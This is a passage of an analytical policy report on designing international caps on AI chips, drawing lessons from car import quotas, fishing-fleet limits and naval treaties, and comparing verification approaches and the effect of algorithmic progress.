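ln(price) = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × weight + b₃ × horsepower + … + year effect

where the other features were fuel economy, a five-speed gearbox and air conditioning. The equation explained 90 percent of the variation in prices. The price it predicts from a car's features is the measure of the car's quality, and the year effect is the price rise that the features don't explain. Feenstra then compared the Japanese imports with small American cars, which he used to estimate how much prices and quality would have risen without the limit.

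| Change from 1980 to 1981 | Japanese imports | Small US cars | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 19.8% | 11.4% | 8.4 |
| Quality | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.3 |

Feenstra attributes about two-thirds of the extra price rise to better quality (5.3 divided by 8.4 is 63 percent). Buyers got nothing for the remaining third. Some of the quality improvement came from selling more of the expensive models and some from changes to the models themselves. For example, the Datsun 810 Maxima became heavier and gained air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard.

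The timing of the model prices weakens this first estimate. They are from March or April of each year, so the 1981 prices come from just before Japan announced the limit. Congress was already considering quotas and makers could have anticipated them, but a longer series is more convincing.

*Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra, 1993) tracks the price and quality of Japanese cars before and after a limit on their number began in 1981. Between 1980 and 1985, the price index rose by 49 percent and the quality index by about 25 percent, so quality accounted for about half of the price rise. Quality rose by 1.3 percent in 1980, 7.4 percent in 1981, 5.0 percent in 1982, and about 3 to 4 percent a year after that. This jump and slowdown is what one would expect if makers adjusted their models to a new rule.

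The split is similar in dollars. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, the average price rose by $2,900 from 1980 to 1985. The figure attributes $1,650 to better quality, $1,100 to the extra profit that makers earned because cars were scarce, and $150 to increases that would have happened under free trade.

Japanese pickup trucks, unlike Japanese cars, faced no limit on numbers, but they did face a 25 percent tariff from August 1980. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found "substantial upgrading" in the cars between 1979 and 1985 but no clear change in the quality of the trucks. Trucks and cars have different buyers, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is better evidence of cause than any of the other cases provides, and it matches the theory. Feenstra also notes that researchers had already observed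 upgrading under import limits on textiles and shoes.

Feenstra calculates that buyers valued the added features at only roughly 90 percent of what they added to the price. He puts the resulting loss at about $500 per car in 1985, nearly a third of the value of the upgrading.

Makers also expanded where the limit didn't apply. Honda began building cars in Ohio in 1982, and those cars didn't count as exports, though Honda had planned the factory before the limit existed. The limit also rose, from 1.85 million cars in 1984 to 2.3 million a year starting in 1985, according to City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past*.

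The car case shows how people choose among items when each uses one unit of an allowance, but it provides little evidence of how fast technology can advance. Air conditioning and bigger engines already existed in 1981, and makers only had to fit them to more of the cars they exported. The limit also applied to each year's exports, so scrapping an old Toyota in America didn't allow an extra one to be exported.

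### Fishing boats

Many governments have tried to prevent overfishing by limiting the number of boats, but owners have kept improving their boats. *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of new electronics, gear, engines and ways of handling the catch, estimates that a boat's ability to catch fish rises by an average of 3.2 percent a year. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed more than 50 studies and found an average of 2 percent. At those rates, a fixed number of boats would have 1.2 to 1.4 times the catching power after a decade, whereas a fixed number of AI chips would have about 20 times the computing power at the low rate of chip improvement.

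Even growth this slow matters if officials ignore it for long enough, and both groups of researchers say officials often do. If each boat improves by 3.2 percent a year, a government has to remove about 3 percent of the boats every year to keep the fleet's catching power constant.

These averages don't show that limits on boats caused the improvement. Owners everywhere bought satellite navigation and fish-finding sonar, which help a boat catch more with or without a limit on the fleet. The effect of a limit is easier to see in the size of boats. In 1969, Canada limited the number of boats licensed to catch salmon in British Columbia but not their size, so owners began replacing small boats with larger ones. The government soon required that a new boat have no more tonnage than the boats it replaced. That rule didn't restrict the type of boat, so owners combined the tonnage of several small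 gillnet boats to build one large seiner, which encircles whole schools of fish and catches more per ton.

The European Union switched from counting boats to measuring physical capacity on a larger scale. In the 1990s it set national targets for both tonnage and engine power. Since 2003, an owner who wants to add a boat has generally had to withdraw at least as much tonnage and engine power from the fleet. This prevents the simplest response to a limit on boats, buying a bigger one with a stronger engine, but it doesn't cover better sonar or nets. Owners can also understate engine power by restricting an engine for certification and removing the restriction later.

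### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) instead of counting each ship as an equal unit, so a larger ship used up more of the allowance. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. At 35,000 tons per ship, the American and British allowances were each enough for 15 ships and the Japanese allowance for nine.

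The treaty also limited how quickly navies could replace their ships. A capital ship could be replaced only once it was 20 years old, unless it was lost by accident. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed not to start building new ones for about ten years, and in 1930 the three largest naval powers extended this pause to the end of 1936. Refits could add up to 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines, but they generally could not change a ship's main guns or side armour.

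These rules stopped a rapid growth in ship size. HMS Dreadnought displaced about 18,000 tons in 1906 and HMS Hood more than 41,000 in 1920, a rate of doubling about every 12 years. In 1921 the United States was building battleships of 43,000 tons and Britain had ordered battlecruisers of about 48,000. Both countries gave up these ships under the treaty. The next big increase came after the limits had ended, when Japan completed Yamato in 1941, at about 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns. The treaty probably caused much of this delay, although the planned ships were very expensive and some might never have been finished anyway.

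After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies competed in whatever it limited less strictly. A cruiser could have up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build any number of them. Few earlier cruisers had been that large, and navies soon built new ones up to the maximum. When the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan and then the United States built large cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns, which counted in a separate category. The two countries also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty capped total carrier tonnage but not the aircraft on board, which improved greatly before 1941.

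Navies kept improving old battleships too. Because the treaty didn't limit speed, Japan could fit the battlecruiser Haruna with new engines between 1933 and 1935, which raised its speed to about 30 knots.

The treaty relied on navies to report their own tonnage, with no inspections. In 1934 Italy began building two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons but that displaced more than 40,000. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal the same year, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

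### Which cases are most like chips?

A case is a better guide to a chip cap if the items improved quickly, owners could easily replace or upgrade them, and owners wanted more of them than the limit allowed. The ranking below is based on all three and involves some judgement.

| Rank | Case | Speed of improvement | Ease of replacement or upgrade | Was the limit binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SALT I | Warheads per US missile doubled in about 3 years (1970–1975) | Fairly easy, since new missiles fitted existing silos | Doubtful for the United States, probably for the Soviet Union |
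| 2 | Japanese cars | Quality rose about 5% a year (1980–1985) | Very easy, since makers could change what they exported each year | Yes, at least at first |
| 3 | Fishing boats | Catching power rises 2–3% a year | Moderate, since boats last for decades but owners can refit them | Yes, in many fisheries |
| 4 | Washington Naval Treaty | Largest ships doubled in size in about 12 years (before the treaty) | Hard, because of the 20-year rule | Yes |
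| 5 | CFE Treaty | Perhaps a doubling in 12 years (illustrative) | Moderate, since armies could rebuild tanks | Seldom, after the first cuts |

Of these cases, only SALT I limited items that improved at anything like the speed of chips. The freeze lasted long enough for the launcher count to become a poor measure of missile forces. The American count was the same in 1979 as in 1967, though the missiles had improved. But SALT I is weak evidence about motives. The car limits are better evidence because they constrained makers from the first year, and makers responded within months.

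The five cases probably understate what would happen to chips. Makers of cars and missiles soon found it difficult or not worthwhile to add more to each unit. Chip owners don't face that problem as long as each new generation is much better than the last. The Washington treaty is less like a chip cap than its rank suggests, because it didn't treat all ships as equal. It is useful as a test of the opposite approach, but its 20-year replacement period would have to be much shorter for chips, which last four to eight years.

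The CFE Treaty comes last, although its counting rule is the model for the cap. Its ceilings remained in force for three decades with little sign that armies were making each weapon more capable to compensate for the limits, because they had thousands fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. A chip cap would have a similar outcome only if owners wanted fewer chips than it allowed.

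## Can a cap be written so that it keeps its meaning?

A cap on the total performance of all chips would hold a fleet's computing power roughly constant if the parties kept the measure of performance up to date. Inspectors would need little more than for a plain count, because a chip's model largely determines its performance. However, no limit on hardware can hold constant what owners can do with it, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year. For an agreement of about two years, a plain count would work nearly as well as a cap on total performance.

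The table applies several cap designs to the earlier example of one million chips, with ages spread evenly over five years and the Rubin as the newest. That fleet starts with about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Where a row gives two figures, the first is for the low rate of improvement (a doubling every 2.3 years) and the second is for the high rate (1.6-fold a year).

| Design | Change in capacity after ten years | What inspectors must check |
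|---|---|---|
| Plain unit cap | 20-fold or 110-fold | Number of chips |
| Performance-weighted cap | None, by the treaty's own measure | Number and model of chips, performance of each model |
| Unit cap that falls 26% a year | None or 5.4-fold | Number of chips |
| Unit cap that falls 37.5% a year | Down 81% or none | Number of chips |
| Unit cap plus a ceiling on each chip at the Rubin's level | At most 1.9-fold or 2.6-fold | Number and model of chips |
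| Unit cap plus a minimum age of eight years | 11-fold or 43-fold | Serial numbers and installation dates |
| Cap on electric power | 14-fold or more | Power meters |
| Production cap of 200,000 chips a year | 20-fold or 110-fold | Output of a few factories |

### Weighting chips by their performance

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a cap on the combined speed of an owner's AI hardware. Under a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s, an owner could have 5 H100s or 16 A100s. In the example, the allowance would be 2.1 million H100-equivalents. A Rubin counts as 4 H100-equivalents, so the owner would have to give up about thirteen A100s to add one. Scrapping working chips early to make room for newer ones would no longer raise the combined speed. As chips improved, the allowance would cover fewer of them, about 49,000 after ten years at the low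 rate of improvement and 9,000 at the high rate.

Any weight leaves something out, and owners would look for chips that are better than their weight suggests. For example, if the treaty measured speed at 16-bit precision, the allowance would cover about 525,000 Rubins, which would supply 4.6 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits. If it used whichever format gave the highest TPP, the allowance would cover only about 238,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for the size of a training run, counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

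Memory is harder to handle. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents but has faster memory than an H100. An owner could in principle fill the same allowance with 14 million H20s, with at least four times the memory bandwidth of 525,000 Rubins. Few owners could house or power that many chips, but even a partial shift to H20s would help owners who mainly run AI agents.

Across the world's chips as a whole, memory bandwidth has so far stayed roughly proportional to computing speed. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the chips' total memory bandwidth had grown 4.1-fold a year, to 70 million terabytes per second. Dividing that by the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives 3.5 terabytes per second for each, close to the H100's 3.35. A weight based on speed alone would therefore have been much less accurate for particular models than for the total, but a cap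 would give owners a reason to choose the models that the weight undercounts.

Scher and colleagues still use speed as their main measure because they think it matters more than any other property of a chip, including memory. But their draft now also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster of 17 A100s exceeds that limit, whereas the speed limit alone allowed about 50. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the memory limit makes it harder to train a large model secretly across many small clusters.

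Links between chips also matter, because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. The draft treats chips as one cluster if, among other criteria, the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. The drafters chose that figure because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so it will need revising as those connections improve. A cap on a country's total could ignore links, but it would then count scattered chips the same as those in a supercomputer.

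### Lowering the number every year

A treaty could keep counting chips but allow fewer each year. To hold capacity constant, the yearly cut must cancel a year of improvement:

yearly cut = 1 − 2^(−1/d)

which is 26 percent for d = 2.3 years. If chips improve 1.6-fold a year, it is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5 percent. After five years, the owner in the example could keep about 222,000 chips at the low rate and 95,000 at the high one.

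These cuts are severe. The owner normally retires 200,000 chips a year, so a 26 percent cut in the first year would force it to scrap another 60,000 early, plus one more for every new chip it added. Because the schedule fixes only the maximum capacity, the owner could still nearly double its actual capacity once by replacing the whole fleet with the newest chips.

Negotiators could misjudge how fast chips will improve. If they cut the cap by 26 percent a year and chips improve 1.6-fold a year, capacity grows by about 18 percent a year, reaching 2.3 times its starting level after five years and 5.4 times after ten. If they cut it by 37.5 percent a year and chips improve at the low rate, capacity falls by 57 percent in five years. Cutting too little threatens the treaty's survival less, because owners who lost more than half their computing power would press their governments to leave. It would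 also prevent most of the 110-fold growth that a plain cap would allow over ten years.

Negotiators could avoid guessing by tying the number to the best chip on sale:

N(t) = N₀ × P₀ / P(t)

Inspectors would then only count chips, and a laboratory would test one new chip model at a time. But whenever Nvidia released a better chip, every owner would be allowed fewer chips, including owners who couldn't buy the new one. If a country's own best chip doubled in performance every three years while the cap fell 26 percent a year, the country would lose about 7 percent of its capacity a year, or 30 percent in five years. China would probably object. A performance-weighted cap avoids this problem because an owner's allowance doesn't shrink when somebody else's chips improve.

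### Limiting how good each chip may be

If a treaty limits both the number of chips and the performance of each, an owner's computing power can't exceed the product of the two. One million chips no better than a Rubin can provide at most 4 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Inspectors would need a list of permitted models and occasional laboratory tests, like those in the US rule on H200 sales. Designers could still make permitted chips cheaper and more efficient, but they would also improve whatever the performance limit didn't measure, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory. The parties would also have to decide what to do about existing chips that exceed the limit.

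A ceiling doesn't have to stay fixed. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose that the United States sell China only chips that are no better than the best ones China makes in large numbers, and also cap how many it sells. They argue that the US lead depends on total computing power, which is the number of chips weighted by how effective each one is. They put that lead at roughly 10 to 1 and suggest aiming for 8 or 9 to 1, which would still allow substantial exports.

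If the number of chips were fixed, the peg would still let total computing power grow as Huawei's chips improved. Huawei plans to go from 0.5 H100-equivalents per chip in late 2026 to 3.6 in 2029. If it kept to that plan, the computing power of a constant allowance of one million chips a year would grow about sevenfold in three years. This is why Phillips-Robins and Tan want officials to set the number of chips based on the ratio between the two countries' computing power.

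That ratio is hard to measure. For Huawei's output in 2025, Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a US government estimate of 200,000 chips and a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 800,000. They also warn against updating the ratio only once a year, as one member of Congress has suggested, because a wrong figure would then apply to a whole year of orders. Chips ordered under that figure would stay in use for years after it was corrected. A cap on holdings would avoid some of these problems if both countries opened their data centres to inspectors, but export limits have to work without China's help.

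### Restricting replacement

A like-for-like rule would let an owner replace a chip only with one of the same performance or less. Taken literally, capacity would stay at 2.1 million H100-equivalents and then decline, because makers stop producing old models. A more practical version would let owners combine slots, as Canadian salmon fishers combined the tonnage of several small boats, so that they could replace thirteen A100s with one Rubin. This would in effect be a performance-weighted cap that applies only when chips are replaced. Negotiators might find it easier to accept, since nobody would have to assign performance weights to the existing chips on the first day.

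A minimum age would delay growth without permanently reducing it. Suppose owners may not replace a chip until it is eight years old, similar to the 20-year rule for battleships. The oldest chips in the example are five years old, so the owner couldn't replace any for three years, and capacity wouldn't grow. Replacement would then resume. A chip that was three years old at the start could be replaced in year five, and one that was new at the start in year eight. By the end of year eight, every chip would again be less than five years old, and the owner would have the same capacity as without the rule. Growth would then stop for another three years.

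Three years is still a long time in AI. Inspectors can easily check the ages of chips if they have serial numbers and installation dates. An exception for broken chips would create a loophole, because owners who wanted new chips could damage old ones or report false failures. The replacement records described earlier would help inspectors catch some of this. Fewer than 1 percent of chips a year needed replacing in those records, so an owner who reported 15 percent would attract attention.

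### Capping electricity or production

Electric power is an attractive unit for a cap because utilities already meter it and owners can't hide it inside a larger package. At 2.5 kilowatts each, one million Rubins need 2.5 gigawatts. But from the A100 to the Rubin, the computing power a site gets from the same electricity has risen about 1.3-fold a year at 16 bits. If that continued, a 2.5-gigawatt cap would allow 3.7 times as much computing power after five years and 14 times as much after ten. At 8 bits, the rise has been about 1.5-fold a year, which would allow nearly 60 times as much after ten years.

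A power cap would thus lose its meaning only a little more slowly than a count of chips. It would also restrict activities it isn't meant to cover. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for use today, but only for coarse detection. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and he found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

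A production cap would limit new chips instead of chips in use. If makers could sell only 200,000 a year and owners kept each for five years, the stock would be one million chips and its capacity would grow just as under a plain cap. But owners would keep old chips longer, because scrapping a working chip would no longer free a slot for a new one. If they kept each chip for eight years instead of five, the stock would be 1.6 million chips with about 17 percent more capacity. Makers would still have an incentive to put more silicon into each package. Counting silicon wafers instead of chips would remove that incentive but not the gains from better transistors.

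Production is also easier to monitor than use is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, while three firms make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore cover a large part of the world's supply from a few sites. Only two of the eight proposals compared in the paper include production caps. A production cap also wouldn't limit existing chips or determine which countries receive the new ones.

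### Who updates the numbers?

Every design except a production cap set as a plain count of chips contains a figure that experts would want to revise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it. The paper concerns limits on training, but its reasoning also applies to chip caps. Ansari cites the European Union's AI Act as a law that allows updates but gives no formula for them. The Act's main threshold for general-purpose models has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP of training, while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

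In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes. Its director can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

If either party can veto changes to the cap, the rule that applies when they disagree matters most. Under a plain unit cap, deadlock leaves the number of chips unchanged while capacity keeps growing, so the party with the best chips gains by blocking a revision. Under a performance-weighted cap, deadlock leaves capacity roughly where it was. Under a falling cap, deadlock leaves the cuts in force, and the party that thinks they are too deep must persuade the other to relax them. Negotiators who expect future disagreements should therefore choose a formula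 they can accept even if it is never revised, and use reviews for the smaller problem of correcting weights.

Reviews also have to be frequent. If a technical body adjusted a plain cap every two years, capacity would grow 1.8-fold between reviews at the low rate and 2.6-fold at the high one. The CFE parties failed to adapt their treaty to new technology, which is a reason to doubt that governments would keep to such a schedule when relations were poor.

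### The case for simply counting

Reading a chip's serial number is easier than measuring its performance, which takes a laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to data centres. More ambitious ways of checking what chips do are much further off. Ansari classes on-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

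However, a performance-weighted cap doesn't need on-chip metering. Inspectors would read each chip's serial number, look up the model and count the chip at the weight listed for that model in a table. The table would be short, since Epoch AI's data on prices and performance covers just 24 types of chip. A laboratory would test a few samples of each new model. The main extra risk is that a maker could slow a chip in a way the owner can later reverse, much as fishing-boat owners restrict an engine for certification. Testing for this would take expertise, but each model would need to be tested only once.

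A better argument for plain counting is that the agreement may be short. The parties could disagree over whether a Rubin is worth 4.0 or 8.8 H100-equivalents, a 2.2-fold difference. A plain count would take about 2.6 years to build up an error that large at the low rate of improvement, and about 1.7 years at the high rate. If an agreement is meant to last two years while governments negotiate something better, weighting the chips might not improve accuracy enough to justify the time spent agreeing on the weights.

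This argument assumes that owners don't rush to replace their chips. Such a rush would add a one-time jump to two years of ordinary improvement. A temporary agreement could prevent that by forbidding owners to replace any chips except failed ones. It should also have a fixed end date, because governments often extend temporary limits when they can't agree on permanent ones.

### A constant share of hidden chips

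No inspection system would find every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for.

In the example, 5 percent is 50,000 chips, which provide about 103,000 H100-equivalents if they are of average quality. Under a plain unit cap, if the hidden chips improved as fast as the declared ones, they would provide about 465,000 after five years and 2.1 million after ten. The hidden chips would then have as much computing power as the entire legal fleet had at the start, even though the inspectors' success rate would not have changed.

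Hidden computing capacity can grow only if someone keeps supplying the hidden sites with new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. The hidden chips would then age and fail. Tracking production is therefore more useful under a unit cap than it first appears, because it stops the hidden stock from growing in capacity as well as in number.

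Larger hidden sites are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone does. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones use the kind found on hospitals and hotels. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than open research.

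The limit is effectively on electricity and cooling, so it will allow more computing power each year as chips improve. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100s or about 4,000 Rubins. Those Rubins are equivalent to 16,000 H100s at 16 bits and 35,000 at 8 bits.

Even a performance-weighted cap doesn't solve this. It would keep a hidden 5 percent at 103,000 H100-equivalents, but newer chips would provide that capacity with less equipment. With Rubins, it takes about 26,000 chips and 65 megawatts. If efficiency keeps rising 1.3-fold a year, it will take only 10 megawatts in about seven years, and an owner who divided it among several sites would get each one below that level sooner.

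### Better algorithms weaken every cap

Developers also find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. People usually call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data may account for most of it. This progress affects all the designs above equally, because none of them limits what people know.

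Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. Barnett and Scher and colleagues both use a figure of threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models on a common scale of capability and got estimates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, by taking the falling price of running open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

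At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds algorithmic progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold, based on combining the trends for different capability levels using subjective weights. Epoch AI thinks the rate is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

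| Reduction in computing power needed, per year | Share still needed after three years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 24% | Gundlach |
| 3-fold | 4% | Scher and colleagues |
| 10-fold | 0.1% | Upper part of Epoch AI's range |
| 60-fold | 0.0005% | MIRI |

These estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach leaves out better data, which may be the largest source of gains. MIRI's figure measures how quickly others match a capability that someone has already demonstrated, which is easier than reaching it for the first time. A rate of 60-fold a year seems unlikely to continue for long. Threefold is a reasonable middle figure, but a treaty that relied on it could easily be off by a large factor within a few years.

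If training efficiency triples each year, then after five years even a perfectly maintained performance-weighted cap would let an owner train models that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. Under a plain unit cap, with chips improving at the low rate, the combined gain would be about 1,100-fold, and better chips would account for a factor of only 4.5. Scher and colleagues note that their own threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall by two-thirds each year to give the same protection. After three years it would be below a single H100. They therefore also propose restrictions on AI research, which they acknowledge are unwelcome.

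Many algorithmic advances might still be possible under a cap on chips. Barnett estimated the hardware used to develop 36 innovations in the training of two leading open models. Half of them would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one H100 provides. He counted only the hardware in published experiments, so the estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale.

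Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago finding that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and prove. One reason, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. The paper estimates that for small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than its 32-fold estimate for hardware. Someone with a few chips could therefore invent a method without learning how valuable it is for large models.

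A cap of one million chips is far too high to leave researchers without enough chips for experiments. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s, and the owner in the example has two thousand times that. Researchers would have to compete with paying customers for computing time, which might slow them somewhat.

Aarne and Petrie accept that algorithms improve but think this matters less than critics suppose. They argue that the same advances also help whoever has the most computing power, so that party should stay ahead and can use its better models for defence. They conclude that an agreement needs to govern the frontier as it moves, rather than hold capabilities below a fixed level. That is a good answer if the cap is meant to preserve a balance between countries. It doesn't help someone who fears that any model above a certain capability would be catastrophic,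 because a cap would only delay the world from reaching that capability.

### Does AI suit counting and capping at all?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. A missile is a weapon wherever it stands, but one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing message at noon with no change that an inspector could see. They say countries compete over hours of GPU time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that "None of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." They also expect China to cheat while the United States complies. (The authors disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the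 category-error argument, with their editing.)

Dodge and Hochberg are right that a count of chips doesn't show how they are used. But their claim about ceilings is too strong for GPU time. One million chips can't run for more than 8.8 billion hours in a year, so a ceiling on chips is also a ceiling on hours. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on AI hardware going to China, including chips that have already left the factory, and those controls would also depend on knowing where chips are. Denying chips to a rival differs from a treaty mainly in trust, since a government can refuse to sell without asking the rival to admit inspectors. Their evidence of smuggling is a problem for both policies.

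Supporters of chip-based agreements reply that computing power is one of the few parts of AI that outsiders can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls it a "quantifiable and verifiable metric" and suggests, without data, that it tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Aarne and Petrie argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable. They cite the US export rule of October 2023. After that rule, they say, smuggling replaced legal ways around the controls. This seems somewhat generous to the rule, since Nvidia sold the H20, a chip that complied with it.

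To address how chips are used, Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a security processor to each AI chip. It could confirm to other governments that the chip was following agreed rules, without revealing the owner's data. This would only partly answer the objection about the legal brief and the phishing message, because rules about the size of a training run are easier to check than rules about the purpose of a request. Ansari adds that such devices need not be impossible to break, since it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with international nuclear safeguards.

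He also finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. By the longest estimate he cites, chips with built-in metering would take eight years to become widespread. Under a plain unit cap, capacity would grow 11-fold in that time at the low rate and 43-fold at the high one. Governments that wanted a cap sooner would have to start with inspectors, serial numbers and a table of weights.
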